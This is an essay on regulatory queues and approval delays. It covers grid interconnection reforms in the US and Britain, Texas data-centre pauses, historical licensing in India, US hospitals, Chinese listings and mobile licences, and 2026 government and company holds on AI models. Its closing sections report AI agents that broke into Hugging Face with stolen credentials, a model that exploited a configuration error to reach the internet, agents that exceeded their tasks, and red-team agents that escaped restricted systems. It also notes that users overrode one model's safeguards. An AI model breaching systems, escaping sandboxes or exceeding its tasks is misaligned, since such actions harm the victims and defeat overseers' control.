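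In an earlier draft, Johnston, Liu and Yang (2024) found that a fee per power plant could increase completed capacity by reducing congestion. In the 2026 version, the gain from such a fee is only about 0.5% at $500,000 per project. The conclusion about faster studies has changed less between versions, although it also comes from a simulation. The model assumes that studies are faster and does not account for the possibility that hurried engineers might make more mistakes. Evidence on drugs approved just before a deadline makes this a serious concern for safety reviews.

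Better information before developers apply may also help, because developers that can see where the grid is full have less reason to apply just to find out. *Waiting in Queue* (2023), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, evaluates two state policies. Massachusetts published how much new capacity its local grids could take, and New York experimented with how developers shared upgrade costs. Projects spent less time pending after each change, but the reduction was much larger in Massachusetts.

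### Order 2023

In 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the American transmission grid, approved a major reform called Order 2023. The order replaces first-come, first-served queues with a first-ready, first-served system. Grid operators now study requests in large batches instead of one at a time. Developers pay more to enter and stay in the queue, have to show their projects are ready, and face penalties for withdrawing. Grid operators can also face penalties for late studies.

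Batches should reduce repeated studies. The operator can work out the upgrades for the whole group, let developers drop out at a set point, and then recalculate for everyone who remains. In the earlier example, PJM would revise B's study once after the deadline instead of each time a neighbour left. The remaining developers may still get a larger bill when others withdraw.

The reform took effect in most regions in 2024, and the queues have since shrunk. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of projects in 2025, and they seem to be giving up sooner. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that the median wait before withdrawal was 21 months in the first half of 2026, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 months in 2024. Interconnection.fyi, which supplies data to Berkeley Lab, credits Order 2023 and says studies now identify unworkable projects earlier.

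That may be right, but the same figures could have improved for other reasons. Once the oldest projects have gone, the next ones to withdraw will have waited less time even if nothing else changes. Market conditions have also changed. Requests for gas plants rose by 86% in 2025 to 253 GW, while solar, wind and battery storage in the queue each fell by 16% to 19%. Order 2023 doesn't rank projects by technology, so the shift towards gas mostly reflects what developers now want to build. PJM and two other operators have also introduced temporary fast tracks for plants they consider essential for reliability.

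Four regional operators signed record amounts of new connection contracts in 2025. This is more encouraging than a shorter queue, which could also result from cancelled applications. Berkeley Lab still considers it too early to judge Order 2023 fully. PJM only opened its first batch under the new system in 2026, with applications due by 27 April.

### Britain puts ready and needed projects first

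Great Britain went further and reordered projects already in the queue. By early 2025 its queue held more than 700 GW, roughly four times what the country needed for its 2030 clean power target, and some projects faced waits of over ten years. According to Weightmans' *Grid Connections And Grid Reform In The UK* (2026), the new principle is "first ready and needed". A project counts as ready if, for example, its developer has secured the land. It counts as needed if it fits the government's plan for how much of each technology the country should have and where. Projects that pass both tests get a firm offer with a connection date. The others lose their dates and can try again later.

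The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the process, kept 283 GW in the reordered queue. Batteries lost the most capacity. *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds* (2026) puts the battery capacity removed from the queue at 153 GW. A sound battery project can still lose its place because developers have proposed far more batteries than the government's plan allows for.

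*Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) reports from NESO's data that most of the capacity that lost a fixed date belonged to developers who opted out of a firm offer. That suggests many of them had been holding a place in case they wanted it later, though some may have had real projects that weren't ready yet.

Not all the projects that moved up have benefited as promised. By June 2026 Britain had offered connections to more than 700 projects, according to Offshore Engineer's *Britain Offers Grid Connections to More Than 700 Projects* (2026). But of 340 advanced projects whose dates the reform was supposed to protect, 210 will have their date or connection point changed. The offers are also late. Mondaq's *Gate 2 Connection Offer Deadlines Updated* (2026) reports that the regulator, Ofgem, let NESO replace its normal limit of seven and a half months with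 fixed deadlines of 30 September 2026 for the first phase and 31 January 2027 for the second. Ofgem later concluded that the reform had failed in several ways. Sorting hundreds of projects by readiness and need is a large review, and ready projects have to wait while officials do it.

Contracted requests in Britain's queue for large electricity users tripled from 41 GW to 125 GW between November 2024 and June 2025, with data centres accounting for about 73 GW of the total, according to Mondaq's *Demand Connections Reform* (2026). By comparison, Britain's peak demand on one day in February 2026 was 45 GW. Anthony at GridteamAI counts about 315 data-centre projects in the queue, while only about 2 GW of data centres are connected. In July Ofgem proposed a special fee for data centres and milestones they would have to meet to keep their places.

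### The Texas queue and the August pause

Texas has the most extreme queue for large electricity users. By August 2026 its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had more than 1,800 requests totalling 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand, set on 22 July, is 91 GW. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that much of the requested load would never come.

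A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, was meant to separate real projects from speculative ones. According to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026), anyone who wants to connect 75 MW or more must control a site, commit money before ERCOT studies the project, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. ERCOT planned to study the first applicants together as "Batch Zero". Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most had to put up $50,000 per MW by 24 July to take part. For a 150 MW site, that comes to $7.5 million.

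Leaving the queue may be expensive for a developer. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer that withdrew would have to pay the utility's costs and would get back only 20% of the remaining deposit. If that applied to the 150 MW site, the developer would lose at least $6 million. After a developer has paid the deposit, a low refund gives it a reason to stay in the queue even if it regrets applying. The commission may allow larger refunds for this reason.

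On 3 August, ten days after the payment deadline, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. ERCOT responded the same day by pausing Batch Zero and approvals to switch on data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres until the audit was complete.

The pause on grid connections didn't apply in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, which include the area around El Paso. Data centres that generate all their power on site and never connect to the grid also appeared to be exempt, though the September order stopped some of the environmental permits they needed.

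In September ERCOT provisionally sorted the requests for Batch Zero, with results reported in National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*:

| ERCOT's classification | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Second tier | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

These add up to more than 474 GW, so they can't cover exactly the same requests as the August total. Even the top tier alone would add demand equal to almost three-quarters of the grid's record.

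The environmental agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November, after ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. The grid pause had not publicly ended by 28 November. ERCOT's reports are due on 10 December, and the commission plans to discuss them on 17 December. Even if the commission lifts the pause, developers may soon face another, because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January.

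The audit got answers from 95% of projects, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Abbott had complained that some data centres ignored an earlier survey of their water and power use, but this time the state could deny them a connection. However, ERCOT asked more than 400 projects for permission to publish their individual answers on energy, water, noise and location, and only six had agreed by early December. An AI authority could probably also get confidential answers from developers by making approval depend on answering, but it would need a separate legal power to publish them.

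### On-site power and other locations

Developers with their own power plants are in the strongest position. Kern (2026) finds in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that the Texas projects going ahead tend to have both their own power and a customer. His examples include the Stargate campus in Abilene, where Oracle says six of eight buildings are finished, and a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* also describes private gas generators as a way around the pause.

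These projects are weak evidence that the August pause changed anyone's plans, because developers had probably been turning to their own generators for some time to avoid waiting for the grid. Builders started work in Abilene in 2024, when the queue was already long but nobody had ordered a pause. The pause made using their own generators more attractive to developers, although turbines are expensive and need environmental permits. The first of those permits after the September freeze appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project on the Texas coast.

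There is less evidence of developers moving elsewhere. Lawyers have pointed out the exempt counties and advised clients in a hurry to consider options outside ERCOT's process, but this does not show that developers have moved. Other states may not be much easier. New York, for example, began a year-long halt on similar projects in July.

Grid connection queues have more effect on who has computing power than on which AI models get trained. A data centre can serve many models over its life, so a company that waits three years for a connection will use it to train whatever model it wants by then. A company that can afford a private power plant doesn't have to wait as long. A smaller rival can rent chips in another company's data centre, if any are available, but then depends on a company that may also be its competitor.

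## Evidence from factory, hospital, share-listing and mobile phone licences

A place in a queue is worth more when it keeps a rival out. The Indian government created such places in dozens of industries from 1952 until 1991, and the largest companies learned to accumulate them. Hospital regulators in the United States, China's securities regulator and the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) have also made applicants wait for scarce approvals. Economists have studied all four systems, though few could measure the wait.

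### Indian factories and the Birla applications

Under a 1951 Indian law, a private company in a listed industry needed a licence to build a factory, expand one substantially or make a new product. According to The India Forum, the licence also set conditions on the factory's capacity. The smallest new factories were exempt.

Officials rationed both industrial capacity and foreign currency. The government's five-year plans set a capacity target for each industry, and a Licensing Committee could reject an application if companies already held enough licences to meet the target. Successful applicants then usually needed the Capital Goods Committee to allocate them foreign currency, because about two-thirds of companies' planned spending on equipment was for imports.

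In 1966 the Planning Commission asked R. K. Hazari, an economist at the University of Bombay, to examine how the licensing system worked. He delivered an interim report that December and a final report, *Industrial Planning and Licensing Policy*, in September 1967. He found that a licence was only an early step. On 1 January 1964, 251 licensed projects had been waiting more than a year for foreign currency, and 93 of them had held their licences since 1960 or earlier. Hazari wrote that companies that seriously meant to build found their licences were "no more than formal passports" to show to the next official.

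The queue for the licence itself was also long. In 1971 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that 2,592 applications were pending, 690 of which had arrived in the three months since the start of April. If applications kept arriving at that rate, Little's law would give an average wait of about 11 months, though the wait would be shorter if officials had already decided some of the applications received since April. In 1972 a deputy minister told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that 37 applications from the state of Rajasthan had been pending for over a year, and partly blamed applicants for sending incomplete information. In 1973 the government told the Lok Sabha that its time limits were 120 days for the larger business groups and 150 days in some other cases.

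#### Holding capacity without building it

The Birla family's group was India's second largest, with more than 300 companies. Between January 1957 and June 1966 it made 938 applications (some counted more than once because the committee reconsidered them) and won 375 approvals. They covered almost every industrial product India could make, except basic steel and electricity.

Filing that many applications made sense under the rules. If each application has a 40% chance of approval and the decisions are independent, a company that files three for the same product has a 78% chance of getting at least one licence. The licence counted towards the industry's target even if the company never built anything, so officials could reject a rival without further consideration on the grounds that enough capacity was already licensed. Applications that the committee had rejected or deferred also kept their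 place ahead of new ones from other companies.

Some applicants were companies in little more than name. Manjushree Industries held licences or provisional approvals for acrylic fibre, bamboo pulp, steel castings and cotton spinning, but its share capital was 5,000 rupees, about $1,050 at the time. Another Birla company, Bikaner Commercial, obtained a licence to make industrial explosives, couldn't raise the money, and proposed to transfer the licence to a tea company under the same management.

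Hazari tried to find out how many of the 375 approved projects went any further. He could find no sign that 209 of them had reached the Capital Goods Committee. Another 51 needed no imports. But the committee had also approved 119 Birla projects that did not appear in the licensing papers he had seen, so some of the 209 may have gone ahead under a different description. He wrote that "in a rash mood" one might say the Birlas did not follow up about half of their licences. He thought it fair to infer that the group tended to pre-empt capacity, but left open whether it had kept competitors out.

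His caution is justified, because the records omit anyone who saw that an industry's target was full and didn't apply. Officials recognised that unused licences deterred genuine investors who came later, and they licensed 10% to 25% more capacity than the target. That may not have been enough, because if companies used only half of their licences, a 25% margin would produce 62.5% of the planned capacity. The extra licences also let more companies compete for the same foreign currency, which lengthened the second queue.

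#### Who got through

One aim of the 1951 law was to prevent the concentration of wealth. In 1959 large and medium-sized business groups made 20% of private applications and received 28% of approvals. By 1964–66 they made 29% of applications and received 30% of approvals, and those approvals covered half of the proposed private investment. Their share of approvals in the later years therefore came mostly from applying more often, and only slightly from a higher success rate.

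Only 19% of the projects stuck for over a year without foreign currency belonged to these groups. They may have been better at getting through the second queue, or they may not have pursued licences that they only wanted to hold. Hazari's figures don't show which explanation is right.

They also show little about attrition. Hazari left deferred applications out of his main analysis and listed them separately. Some never came back to the committee, and he presumed that the applicants had withdrawn them, but nobody recorded why.

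Hazari proposed making large applicants do more work before they joined the queue. Any project above 10 million rupees would need a thorough feasibility report, certified by a recognised consultant. He estimated that this would affect only about 150 projects a year but more than two-thirds of private investment. The proposal resembles the first-ready rules that grid operators adopted decades later.

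An official inquiry chaired by Subimal Dutt reached similar conclusions in 1969. According to The 1991 Project's *Report of the Industrial Licensing Policy Enquiry Committee (1969)*, it found that officials had given the same business groups several licences in one industry, often for excessive capacity and in collusion with the applicants. According to The 1991 Project's summary of *India: Planning for Industrialization* (1970), the economists Jagdish Bhagwati and Padma Desai argued that the physical targets had no economic rationale and that licensing kept companies inefficient by shielding them from competition. On this view, faster decisions would not have fixed the system, because officials would only have filled arbitrary quotas sooner. An AI agency could have the same problem if it set a yearly number of training runs but couldn't explain why that number was safe.

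#### What happened when licensing ended

India abolished licensing gradually, mainly in 1985 and 1991, freeing each industry across the whole country on the same day. In *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*, Aghion, Burgess and colleagues (2008) could therefore compare how the same reform affected factories in states that had amended labour law in favour of employers with how it affected those in states that had amended it in favour of workers.

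After an industry lost its licensing requirement, it grew faster in the pro-employer states than in the pro-worker ones. One likely reason is that companies are more willing to open a factory where they can cut the workforce if sales disappoint. Removing the licence therefore helped most where no other rule restricted companies.

This is stronger evidence than Hazari's, because it compares places before and after the rule changed. But abolition ended refusals, delays and capacity limits together, so Aghion and colleagues can't show how much each had mattered. Differences between states other than their labour laws may also have affected how quickly companies responded.

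### Hospital certificates of need

In many American states, a hospital must persuade the state that local patients need a project, and so get a certificate of need, before it can add beds or buy expensive equipment. New York passed the first such law in 1964, and a federal law of 1974 put pressure on the other states to follow. Legislators feared that hospitals would overbuild and pass on the cost, because insurers and public programmes mostly reimbursed them for whatever they spent.

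Salkever and Bice (1976), in *The Impact of Certificate-of-Need Controls on Hospital Investment*, compared states with and without these controls between 1968 and 1972. They found that the controls did not reduce total hospital investment. Hospitals added fewer beds but spent more on new services and equipment. For instance, a hospital that couldn't get permission for a $5 million wing might spend the money on operating theatres instead.

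Salkever and Bice suggested two reasons. The laws and the officials concentrated on beds, and hospitals still had the money and the ambition to expand. They warned against concluding that the states should have regulated equipment more tightly too, because officials would have had to review large numbers of small purchases.

A compute threshold could have the same effect as a limit on beds. If the rule counted only pre-training, a developer waiting for permission could put the same chips and staff into reinforcement learning. The authority would see fewer large pre-training runs and might think it had slowed progress, when the developer had only changed its training method. The European and Californian thresholds avoid the simplest version of this problem because they add later training to the total.

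#### Building before the rule begins

*The Effect of Certificate-of-Need Legislation on Hospital Investment* (1976), by another economist, Fred Hellinger, also found no significant fall in investment. His results suggested that hospitals had anticipated the laws and invested more beforehand.

Such a rush can make a useless rule look effective. Suppose hospitals in a state invest $100 million a year, and bring forward $20 million of projects when the legislature announces a rule for the following January. Investment is $120 million in the year before the rule and $80 million in the year after, which looks like a drop of a third. But over the two years the hospitals spend $200 million, the same as they would have without the rule. To measure the rule's effect, an economist has to include the months after the announcement and wait until the rush has worn off.

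AI developers could react faster than hospitals, which need years to plan and build a wing. The developer in the earlier example could complete its 87-day run in the three months before a licensing law took effect. It might also cut short its safety preparations to finish in time, and the announcement would then have made the run more dangerous. Legislators could remove much of the incentive to rush by applying the rule to every run unfinished on the day they published the bill. Developers would probably challenge this in court, and those that had started in good faith would have a reasonable complaint. An approval requirement before release would still apply to models rushed through training.

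#### Fifty years of disagreement

Later research has not settled the question, even for beds. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) report lists 15 earlier studies. Salkever and Bice found that the rule reduced the number of beds, as did the economist Paul Joskow, while Frank Sloan and Bruce Steinwald found that it increased them. Three decades after his first paper on the subject, Hellinger (2009) estimated that the laws had cut the number of beds by about 10% and health spending by almost 2%.

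In 2020 Christopher Conover and James Bailey reviewed 90 studies in *Certificate of need laws: a systematic review and cost-effectiveness analysis*. They concluded that the research was inconclusive on spending, access and patients' health, though their own rough calculation put the laws' costs above their benefits. Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *CON Appendix* (2023) goes through the research study by study. The foundation favours free markets, but its notes help to explain why findings differ. For example, one 2020 study reported lower charges for knee surgery in states with the rule but did not adjust for other differences between the states.

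Many studies record only whether a state had the law, although some agencies were strict and others approved nearly everything, so one can learn little from their averages about how a strict agency would perform. States also chose whether to adopt the law, and those with rapidly growing hospitals may have been more likely to adopt it.

Utah, Idaho and New Mexico repealed the rule in the early 1980s, and eight more states followed later in the decade. If the rule had been holding back many worthwhile projects, hospitals should have started them soon after repeal, but Conover and Sloan found in 1998 that spending did not surge. The rule may have blocked little, or hospitals may already have found other uses for the money. The finding is mild evidence against the fear that a long delay always leads to a surge when it ends.

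None of this research isolates the effect of delay. A hospital may have dropped a project because the state refused permission, because it expected a refusal or because it didn't want to spend a year on the application, and comparisons between states don't separate these reasons. Salkever and Bice's result is useful mainly as a warning that people who can't get permission for one thing will often spend the money on another.

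### Chinese companies approved and then held back

China's stock market offers a much cleaner test. For decades, a company needed approval from the national securities regulator to sell shares to the public for the first time. The regulator also sometimes suspended all new listings, usually after share prices had fallen, because it feared that new shares would draw money away from existing ones. One suspension lasted from late 2012 until January 2014.

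*Policy Uncertainty and Innovation* (Cong and Howell, 2021) compares companies that were approved and then delayed by a suspension with approved companies that were not delayed by one. Both groups had passed the same review, so the delay did not mean that officials had found something wrong with a company, and a better application would not have prevented it. In most other studies of waiting, the weakest or most complicated projects wait longest, so it is hard to tell whether they did badly because of the wait or because they were weak to begin with.

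The delayed companies applied for fewer patents while they waited and for years after listing. According to SCCEI's *Government Interventions in Initial Public Offerings and Firm Innovation in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, they were still averaging 18% fewer patent applications four years after their approval. Their estimated time to catch up was 7.7 years, several times longer than any of the suspensions.

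Lack of money explains only part of the fall in patenting. The delayed companies borrowed more and spent less on buildings and equipment while they waited, but both effects faded after they listed and received the money from their shares. Patenting stayed lower even then, and Cong and Howell attribute most of the fall to uncertainty, because nobody could tell the companies when the suspension would end.

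*Corporate Innovation and IPO Interventions* explains why research is so sensitive to uncertainty about when funding will arrive. That uncertainty gives a manager good reason to put off any spending that can't be reversed. Research is riskier than a new warehouse and harder to undo, since a company can sell a warehouse but not a failed experiment. Each stage of research also depends on the one before. If a team breaks up in the first year of a project, the company can't just start the second year's experiments when the money comes. It has to hire new people and repeat some of the work.

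The comparison has some weaknesses. Suspensions followed falls in the market, so the delayed companies may also have faced worse business conditions, though a bad year alone would not easily explain such a lasting gap. Patent counts are a rough measure of innovation. And because the study follows companies after they listed, it is better evidence of how delay affected companies that eventually listed than of how many gave up.

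During the suspension that began in 2012, the regulator ordered companies awaiting approval to recheck their accounts and warned that it would inspect some of them. About 270 of nearly 900 withdrew within months. The wait was probably not the main cause, since the checks gave companies with exaggerated profits a strong reason to leave. Requiring evidence that officials can verify may remove doubtful applicants from a queue much faster than a long wait does.

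The closest parallel in AI would be a government halting training runs it had already approved, perhaps after an accident at another company, without saying when they could resume. The Chinese evidence suggests that the developers might be less inventive for years afterwards. Supporters of pacing might welcome that, but safety research could suffer as well as work on more capable models. The study provides much less evidence about a waiting period with a known end date, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

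### American mobile phone licences

Two mobile phone networks that use the same radio frequencies in the same place interfere with each other, so the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who may use them. The FCC began to consider frequencies for cellular phones in 1968 but did not settle the rules until 1981. In the meantime it had to take frequencies from television broadcasters and decide whether AT&T, the national telephone monopoly, should run the whole service. The first commercial network in the US opened in Chicago in October 1983, after networks had opened in Japan and Scandinavia.

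The FCC allowed two mobile phone networks in each area. It set aside one licence for the local telephone company and gave the other to an outside applicant, which it at first chose by comparative hearing. It received almost 200 applications for the 30 largest cities. The applicants had similar equipment and plans, so their lawyers argued over details such as the exact area each network would cover. Many rivals agreed to merge their applications instead of continuing to compete.

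The FCC switched to lotteries in 1984 because it was receiving far more applications for the smaller cities. Applying cost little and a licence could be worth millions, so new firms prepared applications for people who had no intention of running a phone network. The FCC eventually received nearly 400,000 applications, more than 500 for each area outside the 30 largest cities. In one famous case, a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. The licence reached a company that could use it, but the dentists collected money that could have gone to the public.

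Congress authorised licence auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first one in July 1994. In a 1997 report to Congress, the FCC put the average time from application to licence at about 720 days for hearings, 412 for lotteries and 233 for auctions. It had used the three methods for different licences in different years, and its staff had gained experience over time, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to auctions.

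Auctions could also lead to long waits. In 1996 the FCC reserved some licences for smaller companies and let them pay in instalments over ten years. One of them, NextWave, bid $4.7 billion for 63 licences and filed for bankruptcy two years later. The FCC tried to take the licences back, but the Supreme Court ruled for NextWave in 2003. Most of those frequencies sat idle in the meantime. Because most of the price was due later, NextWave could hold the licences while it waited to see whether they would be worth the money. An authority that auctioned permission for training runs should therefore demand full payment at the start, or cancel any permit that the winner doesn't use by a set date.

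#### Hausman's $100 billion

*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) estimates that the late start of mobile phones cost American consumers close to $100 billion in total, with more than $25 billion lost in a single year.

He measured consumer surplus, which is the difference between what people would have been willing to pay for a service and what they actually pay. To calculate it for a new service, an economist estimates how demand responds to price and then works out how high the price would have to go before nobody bought the service at all. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the yearly surplus is:

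surplus = ½ × revenue ÷ e

Here e is the price elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. Suppose a service earns $15 billion a year. If e is 0.5, the last customer leaves when the price triples, and the surplus is $15 billion. If e is 1, the last customer leaves when the price doubles, and the surplus is $7.5 billion. Consumers lose roughly a year's surplus for each year the service could have existed but didn't.

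The main difficulty is that nobody has observed the price at which the last customer leaves. Timothy Bresnahan, an economist at Stanford, had criticised Hausman's use of a similar method to value a new breakfast cereal. He argued that events such as national advertising campaigns could distort estimates of how buyers respond to price, and so exaggerate what a new product is worth. The cellular estimate uses different data, but it too depends heavily on the elasticity.

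It also depends on when mobile phones could realistically have arrived. Motorola demonstrated a handheld prototype in 1973, but its first commercial model still cost almost $4,000 ten years later, so a network that opened in the early 1970s would have had few customers at first. Japan's network opened in 1979, so a delay of about four years is fairly certain. A ten-year delay is less certain because it depends on how quickly companies could have cut the price. Jeffrey Rohlfs and colleagues at the consultancy NERA assumed ten years in a 1991 study and put the loss at $86 billion. The two estimates are close, but both rely on guesses about a market that didn't exist.

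Even if the true figure was a quarter of this, the loss was far greater than anything the FCC could have gained by taking longer to choose a licensee. Most of it arose before any company could apply for a licence, during the 13 years the FCC spent deciding what to license. Faster hearings would have saved only a year or two. An AI authority might similarly report short review times while developers waited for it to write its first standards.

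Hausman did not need to subtract the harm that the delay prevented, because slow approval of mobile phones protected hardly anyone. The same calculation for an AI model would have to subtract that harm. If made before the decision, it would also have to value a service that nobody has yet used, so it would be far less reliable than Hausman's estimate, which drew on a decade of sales.

Of the four systems, only the Chinese suspensions let researchers observe delay without refusal:

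| | Delay | Attrition | Change in the mix of projects | Main form of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian factories | Often over a year, and three years or more for some | Unrecorded, though many licensed projects were probably never built | Probably favoured large groups, by an unknown amount | Filing many applications to hold capacity |
| US hospitals | Not measured in the main studies | Not measured | Fewer beds and more equipment in the best-known early study, but later results conflict | Investing before the rule began |
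| Chinese share listings | Up to about 14 months after approval | About 30% of unapproved applicants in 2013, mostly because of inspections | Fewer patents for years after listing | Exaggerating profits to win approval |
| US mobile phones | At least four years before any service, then about two years for a hearing | Many rivals merged their applications | Little known effect on the service, but a large one on who profited | Entering lotteries to resell the licence |

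## AI training runs and releases held back in 2026

In 2026 the US government, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly held back the training, use or release of AI models. Some of these projects were ready to go ahead, as were the Chinese companies whose share listings the regulator suspended. In other cases, the AI company had found a problem with its own model or security.

### Anthropic holds Mythos back

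Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February, according to a post by Amodei reported in Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). The models were unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a preview version found thousands of flaws, unknown to the software's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers.

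From April, Anthropic let only selected organisations use Mythos, mainly to strengthen their defences. On 2 June it said it would expand the group from roughly 50 to 200, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports. Later that month it publicly released Fable 5, which a separate legal analysis on Mondaq describes as essentially Mythos with added safeguards.

Amodei says this wait of about four months probably used up much of Anthropic's lead, which was only several months long. He was defending his company against a critic, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice, but the claim is plausible. By October, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The wait let some defenders repair their systems before the model's public release and gave the public a version with stronger safeguards.

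### The June executive order

Mythos also made the Trump administration more willing to examine models before release. Some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump was going to sign an order in late May but cancelled the ceremony after objections from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. On 2 June he signed a similar text, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026).

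The most important change was a shorter review. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

Under the order, officials use a classified benchmark to measure how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can voluntarily give the government access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next.

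The 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, according to the full text of the order in Magnolia Tribune's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026), though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model to themselves. If a developer gave officials access on 1 September, its partners might receive the model on 1 October and the public in December, without anyone exceeding the limit.

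A developer couldn't sue to enforce the 30 days either. The order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government, which is standard wording for executive orders.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic gave the government a preview of Fable before its release and cooperated on reducing the model's risks. Within days of the release, reports claimed that users could override Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

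Anthropic could not tell Americans from everyone else, so it switched off both models worldwide. On 26 June the department let a limited group of vetted users return to Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

The department never published a test that Anthropic had to pass, and the company chose to work with officials instead of going to court. One customer, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, did sue, claiming that losing the models had significantly affected its business. The June order took away a service that customers had already built into their work, whereas they can keep using the old model when an authority delays a new one. For a model sold all year, 19 days offline would cost about 5% of annual revenue, even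 if every customer came back.

### OpenAI waits for the "green light"

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, two weeks after the Fable order. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news". It also quotes an 8 July Axios report that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

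OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance. The model seems to have changed little during that time, since nobody has reported that officials asked for a particular change. Officials may have found nothing to fix, or they may have asked for improvements privately.

### Licensing without published criteria

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, because the government decided which models needed attention, who could use them early and when the public could have them. Anthropic had cooperated and still lost its models for 19 days, so OpenAI had good reason to treat officials' later request to wait as an instruction.

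Section 3 of the executive order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That is accurate, but it applies only to the review process in that section. The Commerce Department's power over exports comes from other laws, and the order does not restrict its use. Officials can therefore run a voluntary review under the order and use a different power to punish a company that refuses to take part.

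It is debatable whether this counts as a licence. No statute required OpenAI to get approval, and the argument relies heavily on two episodes less than a month apart, both before officials had finished designing the review. The think tank itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The threat of export controls may also be weaker next time. They restrict foreigners, and they cut off American users in June only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. The company has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' nationality.

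The lack of basic protections for the developer is harder to defend. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but objects that a developer can't find out what makes a model covered, when the review period starts, who chooses the partners or how to appeal. Roughly 100 organisations had early access by August, but officials had published no criteria for joining them. The White House then decided to keep the finished framework secret. A court would find few of the Freedman requirements in this process, although both decisions came quickly.

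De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model by default. If officials were still worried on the last day, they would have to name a legal power and give their reasons. She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. Those figures could be used to check whether the 30-day limit holds in practice.

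Anthropic has proposed moving the decision to a court. Under its draft bill, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request and after finding an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. Developers would get the court hearing they did not have in June, but officials might struggle to prove an imminent threat from a model that nobody had used yet. Another concern is that Anthropic wrote the standard and would be regulated by the bill.

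### OpenAI pauses its own training

In July, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that for two weeks it had halted some of its reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It has since introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't resolve the alert in that time, the system pauses the activity automatically, Fortune (2026) reports. An automatic pause has an advantage over one that needs a manager's approval,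 because the manager may be under pressure to finish the run.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, on 3 September, soon after the August holds.

On about 20 September, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* calls this the company's second pause in three months. It also reports that, shortly before the pause, news had emerged of OpenAI agents exceeding their tasks on US government websites.

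This time OpenAI described what it did during the pause. It had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted research systems, and they succeeded in several ways. They found previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and tightened its monitoring. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

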